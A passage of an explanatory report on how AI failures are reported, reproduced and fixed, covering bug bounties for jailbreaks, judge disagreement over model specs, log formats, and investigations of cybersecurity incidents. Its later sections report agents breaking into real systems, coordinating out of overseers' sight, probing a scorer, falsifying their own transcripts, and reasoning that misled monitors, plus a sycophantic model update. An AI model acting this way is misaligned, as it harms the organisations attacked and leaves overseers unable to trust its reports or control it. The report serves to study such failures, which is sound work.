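- **Consistency:** does the behaviour contradict the model's documentation?

The third criterion serves the same purpose as the "expected behaviour" field in a bug report. The reporter's own expectations count only if the model card supports them.

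The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common reason was that the report showed only one example of a well-known kind of failure, typically a single prompt that had got past the safeguards. In computer security, one working attack usually proves that a program has a hole. McGregor and colleagues argue that one bad output from a model is different, because it could reflect a systematic problem or just be an unlucky sample.

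Suppose a model card says that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. One request that gets through doesn't contradict the card, since about one in 20 should. But if a reporter writes 20 new requests of one particular kind and 8 get through, that is very hard to explain as bad luck, because at a true rate of 5%, 8 or more would get through only about three times in a million. The 95% figure is therefore wrong for that kind of request, even if it is right overall.

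This argument only works if the documentation gives a rate. If a card states only that a filter is designed to prevent harmful use, readers will disagree, depending on how strictly they read it, about whether a single failure breaks that promise or no number of failures could.

A single striking transcript can still matter. In a 2026 account of a deliberate search for failures in its models, Anthropic suggests asking whether a situation like the one in the transcript could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. The company also warns that its frequency estimates are rough, partly because it tailored some scenarios to particular models.

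### Small and large bounties

Many participants were used to reporting security holes and didn't see why the panel kept rejecting working examples. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for an interesting single prompt and a $500 bounty for evidence of a systematic failure.

The small bounties kept people interested, but they also rewarded the kind of submission the panel had been rejecting. Participants could mass-produce ways around the safeguards and claim $50 for each. At the end of the first day, the panel stopped paying the small bounty for these attacks and accepted them only as part of a more general demonstration.

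One security engineer started with single prompts and was annoyed when the panel rejected them. He then collected some bounties of $50 each, and was annoyed again when the rules changed. After several conversations with the panel, he produced systematic evidence, won two $500 bounties and received a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid out.

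McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They may be right, but the conversations could explain his improvement just as well. The event had no comparison group, such as participants who worked without the rubric or the small bounties, so it can't show that either led to better reports. The panel also changed its criteria halfway through and gave generous individual help that a company with thousands of reporters could not easily match.

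The organisers' software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't show the panel only the failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data. The software didn't let participants mark each reply as acceptable or not, and McGregor and colleagues consider such labelling the most valuable feature they could have added. A failure rate depends on which replies the reporter counted as failures, so readers need to see those decisions to check it.

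The decisions were often hard. Whether a reply was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, which the panel couldn't know. Some material that is illegal or taboo in one country is acceptable in another. The panel consulted legal experts on some reports, and had to find out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues conclude that a developer who can't judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use. This would make triage easier but could remove uses people value, such as asking medical questions.

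### The legal-advice case

One participant with a background in policy research ignored the safeguards and read the model card. Its claim to support all common uses seemed to include legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. Other documentation, which the participants had not seen, already ruled out this use. The panel accepted the report and added a warning to the model card.

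The problem was realistic. McGregor and colleagues point to two earlier incidents in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had made up. They say the new warning substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat this, which seems optimistic because it depends on lawyers reading the model card. OLMo itself was unchanged and would presumably have kept giving legal advice to anyone who asked.

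The report was still a complete success under the event's rules, because the flaw was a mismatch between the model and its documentation, and the edit removed the mismatch. Judging models only against their documentation therefore has a weakness, since a developer can resolve any report by promising less. A tracker for model failures would need separate labels for "changed the model" and "changed the documentation", which Herzig and colleagues found mixed together under FIXED.

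The case also showed how much a model card's omissions matter. The organisers had in effect allowed every use that they didn't forbid. A model card could instead list the uses for which the developer has evidence of safety and treat all others as unsupported. A report about legal advice would then fail the consistency test unless legal advice was on the list. McGregor and colleagues expect a mixture of the two approaches to work best.

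### Which part failed?

Even a clear violation may be hard to attribute to one component, because most AI products combine several. While processing reports, the panel discovered that the link between WildGuard and OLMo was more permissive than expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system sent it to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking it, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway.

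Participants couldn't see this arrangement, so a report that "the filter let this through" could have described two different failures. WildGuard might have missed the request, which would be a fault in the filter, or it might have caught the request and OLMo answered anyway, which would be a fault in the model or in the organisers' decision to rely on it. McGregor and colleagues recommend that documentation describe the performance of the whole system, which at least gives outsiders something they can test.

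The kettle shop has the same problem. If its instructions to the assistant contained an old "60-day guarantee" from a sales campaign, the employee's report would look the same, but the model would have followed them correctly and the fault would be the shop's.

### Rules and judgement

Developers now publish statements of expected behaviour that are much longer than a model card. OpenAI's Model Spec combines broad principles with specific rules, such as keeping most refusals to a sentence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours cultivating good values and judgement over giving the model clear rules, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

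It is easier to show that a model broke a rule than that it used poor judgement. Anthropic's measurements reflect this. *Constitutional Adherence*, a web version of part of the company's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which another model invents situations where following Claude's constitution would differ from ordinary good behaviour. Responses are scored from −3 (a clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment) on each of 15 dimensions, with 0 for a competent but unremarkable response. On a scale like this, somebody still has to choose the score below which a response counts as a failure worth reporting.

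### Do readers of the same document agree?

Judges given the same written specification often disagree about whether a response violates it, at least on hard cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated questions that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values. They then gave three judge models the whole Model Spec and asked whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as violations or unclear, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. The judges' kappa was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

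In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge passed the response because everything in it was true, while another failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. OpenAI's principle of factual accuracy doesn't settle whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also found cases where no response could satisfy the whole Model Spec. OpenAI tells its models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid helping with dangerous things. When a request could be legitimate research or a real threat, the model breaks one principle by answering and the other by refusing. A reporter could file either response as a failure and quote the Model Spec in support.

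Judging a response by the exact wording of a specification can also produce the wrong verdict. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used judge models to check responses against a passage of OpenAI's Model Spec about preventing imminent harm. The passage asks the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice, so the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the wording of the passage, not to the models, so the right response to such a report would be to rewrite the passage.

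He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that when a rule is ambiguous, judges can follow earlier rulings and higher courts can correct them, while AI developers have few equivalents. Using 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, they tested two remedies borrowed from law: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling judge models how to interpret them. Both made a panel of judge models more consistent.

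More detailed definitions can help a great deal. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with long documents full of rulings on borderline cases. The harassment document is over 300 lines long. On WildChat, this cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57. People handled the long documents less well than models did. The table gives the number of cases per 1,000 in which three readers of the same document did not all agree about a user's intent.

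| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

Berlin and Swanda found that people tended to put each conversation in a single category even when several applied, and to react to alarming language without working through the rules. But models that agree with each other could all be making the same mistake.

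The disagreement rates on WildChat were also low, at no more than 66 per 1,000 even with the short definitions, because most ordinary conversations are plainly harmless. In Zhang and colleagues' test, each pair of judges disagreed on 23% to 32% of responses. The conversations reported to a developer are probably more like those in the second test, because people don't report conversations that went well.

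Berlin and Swanda also separate the question of whether the user was trying to cause harm from whether harmful material appeared in the conversation, which the DEF CON panel had to answer together. If someone asks for an abusive message and the model refuses, the user was trying to cause harm, but no harmful material appeared. A failure report about the model mainly concerns the second question.

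Raters agree fairly well when the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people each read 30 responses and decided whether each response was an example of one named violation. They agreed with a judge model 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and with each other about as well. A reporter can narrow the question in the same way by quoting the rule they think the model broke.

Careful drafting will not remove every dispute. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement over safety labels. Some labellers misapply the task, for example by judging the question instead of the answer. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, for example about a response that declines to help but explains how to search for the information. People's values can also differ, for example over factual answers about sex. Better instructions can help with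 the first two, but when values differ, the developer has to choose a position and state it.

### When are two outputs the same failure?

A developer who has decided that an output is a failure still has to decide whether it is a new one. In *When Testers Should Consider a Bug a Duplicate*, Stahl writes that software developers consider two reports duplicates if the same mistake in the code causes both problems, but he argues that testers should err on the side of reporting too much.

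Duplicate reports seem to do less harm than people assume. *Duplicate Bug Reports Considered Harmful . . . Really?* (Bettenburg, Premraj and colleagues, 2008) compared 16,511 Eclipse reports with their 27,838 duplicates. Developers usually ignored the contents of duplicates after closing them, but merging them into the main reports would have raised the average number of operating systems listed for each bug from 1 to 1.63 and roughly doubled the number of different screenshots and stack traces. When the researchers added duplicates to the training data of a program that suggests who should fix a bug, the right developer was among its top five suggestions 56% of the time, up from 51%.

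They didn't test whether the extra information led to faster repairs, and they acknowledge that it might distract developers. Reading it all also takes time, so Hao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Are duplicates really harmful?*, studied ways to summarise duplicates automatically.

Duplicate reports can also show how reliable people's judgements are. *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* (2015) used them to check whether two people give the same bug the same severity, and concluded that severity labels are unreliable. An AI developer could likewise use duplicates to check whether its triagers agree on what counts as a failure.

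Duplicate reports are harder to recognise for models than for ordinary software, because there is usually no faulty line of code to which two reports can both be traced. Software teams can find many duplicates by comparing the text of reports. *Duplicate Bug Report Detection* (2022) found that a simple technique already in practical use worked about as well as a recent research tool. Comparing text is less reliable for model failures, because almost identical prompts can fail for different reasons and very different prompts can expose the same weakness.

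Developers can test whether two bad outputs are the same failure by checking whether a single change fixes both. Suppose the shop's assistant invents a 60-day guarantee in one chat and free return postage in another. If an instruction to quote only the listed policies stops both, the shop can treat them as one failure. If the assistant still offers free postage, the shop has two failures. The test is less useful for a broad change such as retraining, which could remove several unrelated failures at once. It also can't help with triage, which happens before anyone has tried a fix. At that stage, developers can group reports by the rule the model broke and the conditions in which it did so.

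The number of reports about a fault is a poor guide to how much information they add. At Eclipse, 33 people reported one memory fault over almost 900 days. For another fault, a single tester filed 40 reports in one minute, probably with a script. The first set of reports showed that the problem was widespread and persistent, while the second probably gave developers little more information than a single report would have.

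A flood of near-identical prompts is like the second group, and paying a bounty for each prompt encourages such floods. Forty variations on a prompt are more useful in a single report that includes the number of failures and how the reporter chose the wordings. Separate reports from customers who got the invented guarantee after asking in their own words are more like the first group. The shop should link these reports, keep what each one adds, and count customers rather than prompts.

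## Can a saved record stand in for steps to reproduce?

A good record can prove that a failure happened and show what led up to it, but it can't show how often the failure would happen again. To learn that, somebody has to run the model again, even if only from a saved point partway through. Records matter most when nobody can or should repeat the failure. For example, if an agent breaks into a real company's database, a faithful reproduction would mean breaking in again.

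### Crash records in software

Software developers often work from records of failures they never saw. *Do Stack Traces Help Developers Fix Bugs?* (Schröter, Bettenburg and Premraj, 2010) studied how Eclipse developers used stack traces and found strong evidence that the traces were valuable to them.

A trace narrows the search, but it may not include the faulty code. Suppose one function in a shop's program reads a price from a file and stores an empty value by mistake. A minute later, another function tries to add the price to a total, and the program crashes. The trace lists the adding function and the functions that called it. It omits the one that stored the empty value, because that function had already finished. The developer still has a good start, since they know which value was empty and can search for the code that sets it. Chen and colleagues found real cases in which the code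 that developers fixed did not appear in the logs attached to the report, although it was reachable from code that did.

Many programs send crash records to their developers automatically. When a program fails, it collects the stack trace, its version and some details of the computer, and a server groups reports with matching traces. Developers can then see how common a crash is and which versions it affects, without any user writing down steps. *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?* (2019) started from 2,083,979 crash reports for Eclipse and extracted 126,026 different traces for one popular release. Coelho, Bonifácio and colleagues (2024) write that finding the faulty code among so many reports is still hard.

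Automatic crash reports also miss any failure that the program can't detect. Firefox didn't crash when it showed the wrong search icon. The kettle shop's assistant doesn't crash when it invents a guarantee either, because the software around the model is working as designed.

Capture-and-replay tools such as rr record everything that enters the program from outside, including keystrokes, network replies and clock readings, and the order in which parallel tasks ran. During replay, the tool supplies the same inputs in the same order, so the program repeats its calculations and fails in the same way. The developer can pause it anywhere and inspect its memory. However, recording slows the program down, and the file may contain whatever the user typed, so these tools suit testing better than everyday use.

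### What a transcript can and can't replace

Unlike a stack trace, which points towards a place in the code, a transcript shows what a model did without pointing to a cause in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model uses a large share of them to compute every token, and there is no single line that contains the 60-day guarantee. A developer reading the employee's transcripts may find the exact word where a reply went wrong and still not know what to change.

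In another respect, a transcript is more useful than a trace, because anyone with the same model can return it to a given moment by supplying the text up to that point. This works because a model's next-token probabilities depend only on its weights, its settings and the text it has received so far, apart from small rounding effects. Doing the same for an ordinary program would take a copy of its memory. However, the transcript doesn't restore the model's surroundings, such as the shop's order database.

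The logs from Inspect, an open-source framework for testing models built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), are a good example of what to save. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the details Inspect records for each model call. The log also holds the messages and events of the whole session and some information about the test.

| What a reader needs to know | What an Inspect log holds |
|---|---|
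| Which model replied, and when | Model name and completion time for each call |
| What the model received | All input messages and the tools available |
| Which settings applied | Generation settings and the raw request to the model's interface |
| What the model did | Its output, including tool calls, and the events that followed |
| Whether anything interfered | Errors, retries, and whether the reply came from a cache |
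| Whether the test finished | A status of "started", "success" or "error" |

The cache entry is easy to overlook. If the software saved the first reply and returned it 19 more times, the tester has only one result. Recipients don't need to use Inspect's compact file format, because UK AISI's *inspect log* describes a command that prints any log as plain text.

Tool results cover only the part of the environment the agent looked at. If the shop's assistant looked up one order, the log contains that order but not the rest of the database. A developer who wants to rerun the assistant and let it act differently also needs a copy of the database, because the assistant may look up something else.

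Logs can also have gaps. UK AISI's Inspect changelog lists a fix that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript. If an action is missing from an older log, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't take it.

### An investigation without reruns

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. The investigators couldn't rerun the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own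 researchers.

The records showed that about 1,200 of the agents used the board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

The saved records were less conclusive about the agents' motives. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. An AI classifier detected this interest in 97 of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but it also detected an interest in solutions or in records of other attempts in 89 of them. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

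Without reruns, METR also couldn't say how often the same thing would happen again. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Because the agents were reading one another's messages, that figure is closer to the result of a single run with 533 participants than to a failure rate from 533 separate runs. A fresh group might never have started an attack.

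METR carefully checked how complete its records were. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR and OpenAI traced a sample of board messages back to the agents that wrote them, they found that these transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied transcripts from every agent that a simple search linked to the board. METR repeated the check with 100 random messages, found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, and identified the likely agent behind six more. It estimated that it now had a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset.

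Until it had the fuller set, METR didn't know that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the recorded command or result of some tool calls was false. The agents were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly assumed would read the transcripts. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. An agent's log is more trustworthy if it comes from a separate system that the agent can't reach.

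The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When it tested the method on known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours.

Finally, the investigators couldn't read everything themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

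### Rerunning from a saved midpoint

If the model is still available, a developer can cut a transcript at a chosen point, give the model everything before that point, and sample many continuations. The share in which the model makes the same choice estimates how often it makes that choice in that situation.

Continuing a failed chat from a saved point measures the failure rate after that point, not the failure rate of the whole task. Suppose the kettle shop's developer cuts a failed chat just after the assistant has written "We accept returns within 60", and 19 of 20 continuations grant the refund. The assistant rarely recovers once it has written "60", but the test doesn't measure how often it writes "60". If it does so in 15% of chats, the failure rate by this route is about 14%, not 95%.

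Anthropic used this method in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Its models were doing hacking exercises that were supposed to be simulated, but a configuration error connected them to the internet, and they gained access to real organisations' systems. The company couldn't repeat these attacks, so in longer reruns another model made up the responses from the outside world.

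In one incident, an internal research model recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

The model might still have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 130 actions. But if it had settled on continuing, it might never have stopped. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is more likely.

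Developers can also edit the transcript before a rerun to test what influenced a choice. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic reran key moments with different additions:

| Addition to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
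| An instruction to the model forbidding access | 0% |

The 23% consisted almost entirely of reading, with few attempts to change anything or get past security. Information about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made little, because Opus 4.7 had already recognised that it was. The permission information is a cause in the useful sense that a developer could change the instructions and expect different behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the model assumed it had permission.

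Earlier turns in the transcript can also influence the result. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic reran the incident with an added reminder to stay within the exercise. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from that action. A rerun that starts after a model has begun misbehaving may therefore partly measure its tendency to continue.

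### Written reasoning as evidence

Transcripts of recent models often include written reasoning, but that reasoning may not explain why a model acted as it did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that conclusion, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote.

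Its main reason was a comparison between Mythos 5 during the incident and separate copies of the same model. Anthropic showed the copies each tool result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% of the results to be probably from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Reruns also showed that what Mythos 5 wrote could change without changing what it did. When it was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to write that the target might be real, up from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of reruns with or without the stronger evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by the original route.

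Questioning a model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. In 75% of attempts, Opus 4.7 answered that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question included a promise to keep the answer private. Anthropic also examined the models' internal calculations and found weak evidence that some written statements didn't match them, but it considers these methods hard to interpret.

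Misleading reasoning can affect automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the reasoning, and about 50% when given only the messages, tool calls and results. A triager could likewise read the actions before the model's account of them.

### Checking a fix without repeating the event

Saved midpoints can also be used to test later models. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 100%. On the internal research model's transcript, though, Opus 5 almost never held back. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models were continuing another model's behaviour and might never have reached that point themselves.

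Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that started from the beginning. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such an action only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake. The results are good evidence that the newer models behave better in this simulation, but weaker evidence about how they behave on the real internet. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

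The company never found a single root cause, but it did find that a version of Mythos 5 with more training on when to stop or respect limits showed less biased reasoning than the released version. An outside reporter with only a transcript could not have found this, because it required training another version of the model.

### Partial records and privacy

An excerpt can mislead even if every word in it is accurate. The end of the internal research model's transcript shows the model recognising a real company and stopping, but the few hundred actions before that show it breaking into another organisation's system. Reporters should send the whole session and, if they have others, say how they chose that one. The DEF CON organisers avoided the problem by recording every prompt and reply themselves.

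Developers can overlook relevant records too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An outside reporter can't run such a search, but can help the developer find the original record by including a session identifier.

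A complete record is also more likely to contain private information. A customer's chat about a kettle may include a name, an address and an order number. An agent's logs can hold passwords or other people's files. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model downloaded a real company's user records.

Removing these personal details protects people but changes the input, and an obvious placeholder can make the chat look like a test. The shop can keep the original under restricted access and send a copy with realistic fake details, after checking that the made-up guarantee still appears at a similar rate when the copy is used.

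## What do AI developers ask reporters for, and do reports lead to fixes?

AI developers' reporting forms differ widely, and most don't record which version of a model failed or how the reporter was using it. Reports have contributed to fixes at Anthropic and OpenAI, but there seem to be no public figures on how often this happens or whether better reports make fixes more likely.

### Twelve reporting systems

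When designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI failures. They accessed the systems between July 2025 and January 2026, counted the fields in each, and checked each against a list of 29 kinds of information, such as severity, date and supporting evidence. The table covers eight of the 12, plus FLARE-AI. It gives a range where a form shows extra fields depending on earlier answers.

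| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne, another bounty platform | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| Google's AI bounty form | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | 13 |
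| MITRE ATLAS, which tracks attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| OECD's proposed framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

The number of fields in a form is a poor measure of how much information it collects. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has about half as many fields as its content form but covers more kinds of information, probably because one text box can include prompts for several things.

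The list of 29 items includes both intended behaviour and reproduction instructions. Longpre and colleagues define the second as instructions for "reliably replicating the issue", which the employee with the kettle report can't provide because the failure is intermittent. Another item, prevalence, combines how widespread a failure is with how often it occurs. This would make it hard to distinguish a failure that affects every customer in one chat out of 50 from one that affects 2% of customers every time, although a developer would investigate them differently.

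Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it. They also need the reporter's location, because laws differ between countries. The name "Claude", for example, covers several model families and versions, with or without extended reasoning. People use them on Anthropic's website, through its programming interface (API) or inside other companies' products. Most of the forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

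### Short forms and detailed reports

Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, including 14 academics and 9 people who worked for AI developers. The security researchers in the group tried early versions of FLARE-AI by reporting real flaws they had previously found.

People who report flaws wanted a short form and warned that too many required fields would discourage reporters. Organisations that receive reports wanted more detail, in a format their software could sort. Some academics questioned whether reporters could answer everything on the form. One section asked what had caused the flaw, such as the training data or the system prompt, which an outsider usually can't know.

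FLARE-AI's compromise is a small required core with many optional fields. A reporter must supply:

- an identifier for the reporter, although the form allows anonymity
- the AI system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the type of impact
- the date and time

Reproduction steps, session identifiers and statistical evidence are optional. Two early questions, on whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, determine which other fields appear. The employee could file the kettle report without saying that it was 3 chats out of 20. It is reasonable to accept a report without these details, since triagers can ask for the count later, but much of the useful evidence then depends on the reporter's goodwill.

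The session identifier is probably the most efficient optional field, because it may let the developer find the exact messages, model version and settings. Several developers wanted something easier than typing it in, such as an automatically generated link. The identifier doesn't help a developer that has deleted the log or restricts staff from reading it, or any other organisation that receives the report.

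Even a detailed form can produce an unclear report. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues published, a researcher has extracted part of a model's weights. The field for the affected system lists "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)" with the version "GPT-3.5-Turbo", which combines three access routes and gives no dated version. The description names two other models, ada and babbage. The prevalence field contains only "uncommon". The steps make clear that the attack requires API access, so a developer could probably work out the missing details.

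The consultation is good evidence of what people want, but it didn't test whether those things work. Longpre and colleagues write that shorter forms make people more likely to submit reports, which is plausible, but they didn't measure this. Moran measured both writing time and readers' success for Android bugs, but no similar experiment with AI failures appears to have been published.

### Failures that developers won't accept

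A reporter with good evidence may still find that the failure is out of scope. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products rely heavily on AI. It found that 36% had no channel for such reports and only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws.

| Type of problem | How often policies put it in scope |
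|---|---|
| Extracting a copy of the model | 90% |
| Inputs designed to fool a model | 80% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 17% |

These percentages presumably cover only the policies that mention each problem, so they are based on at most 48 companies. The invented guarantee is a hallucination, the type of problem companies were least willing to accept. The shop would not have been in the sample, because Piao and colleagues left out businesses that only install a chatbot on their website.

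They also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving these companies and found that most concerned harmful or misleading content. Bounty programmes therefore tend to exclude the failures the public notices most. Some companies accept content complaints outside their bounty programmes. Google, for instance, covers three of its four categories of prompt attack in its bounty and directs content violations to separate channels.

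Companies may keep the scope narrow partly because they prefer problems they know how to fix. The bounty programme that OpenAI launched in March 2026, which has the 50% reproducibility rule for hijacked agents, may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A missing permission check easily meets the second condition, but a model's tendency to invent shop policies may not.

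Reports required by law have a different purpose. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents and investigate them. Until they have informed the authorities, providers may not change the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, lists four things for a report of a critical safety incident: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law's text requires reproduction steps or a failure rate. That makes sense for a first notice, because the harm has often already happened and the authorities need to know quickly. To judge whether it could happen again, a regulator would have to request more information.

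### What a fix can be

Developers can respond to a valid report in several ways, and most of them can stop the reported failure without stopping others like it.

| Fix | What it might mean for the kettle report | How the failure could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Train the model on examples of correct refusals | It learns to handle kettles and still invents policies about postage |
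| Changed system prompt | Add "Never offer a 60-day guarantee" | The assistant offers a 90-day one, and other shops' assistants are unaffected |
| Filter | Block any reply that contains "60-day" | A reply that says "two months" gets through |
| Return to an earlier model | Use last month's version | The earlier version fails too, but less often |
| Repair to the serving software | Correct a fault in how the servers choose tokens | A second fault causes the same symptom |
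| Changed document | Warn customers that the assistant may be wrong about refunds | The assistant behaves exactly as before |

Suppose the assistant invents a guarantee in 200 of 10,000 refund chats. It says "60-day" in 120 of them and names another period in the other 80. The shop installs the filter, and a developer sends the employee's original message 300 times without seeing the false promise. The fix appears to work for that message, but about 80 in every 10,000 refund chats will still include a guarantee that doesn't exist. To catch those, the developer has to test new wordings and look for any invented policy.

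Further training is the only fix in the table that changes the model's weights to correct the behaviour, so it has the best chance of removing a general tendency. It can also cause new problems. For example, an assistant trained too heavily to refuse refunds might refuse one for a kettle that arrived broken.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI's quickest well-documented fix used two of these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using, which reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

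By Sunday, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. That night, the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the expected behaviour was clear, but no pre-release test measured it. The company's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive.

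User feedback had probably also helped cause the failure. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often like agreeable answers, so a flattering reply could earn a thumbs-up and still be a failure. A written report can explain what was wrong with a reply, which a rating can't do.

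This case shows that user feedback can contribute to a quick fix, but it provides little evidence about reproduction steps. The update had reached everyone at once and the previous version was still available, so OpenAI could undo the change before it understood the cause. Its account doesn't give the rate of sycophantic replies before or after the rollback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had also promised to change its training methods and system prompts, since restoring an old model wouldn't prevent the same problem in the next update.

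### Three server faults at once

Anthropic had a harder time in August and September 2025, when users complained that Claude had got worse but described different symptoms. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August | Some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
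| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Change undone on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out before the random choice | Change undone model by model, from 4 September |

The compiler is the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Its bug depended on the batch size, on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether engineers were using debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. A workaround for a related problem had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause.

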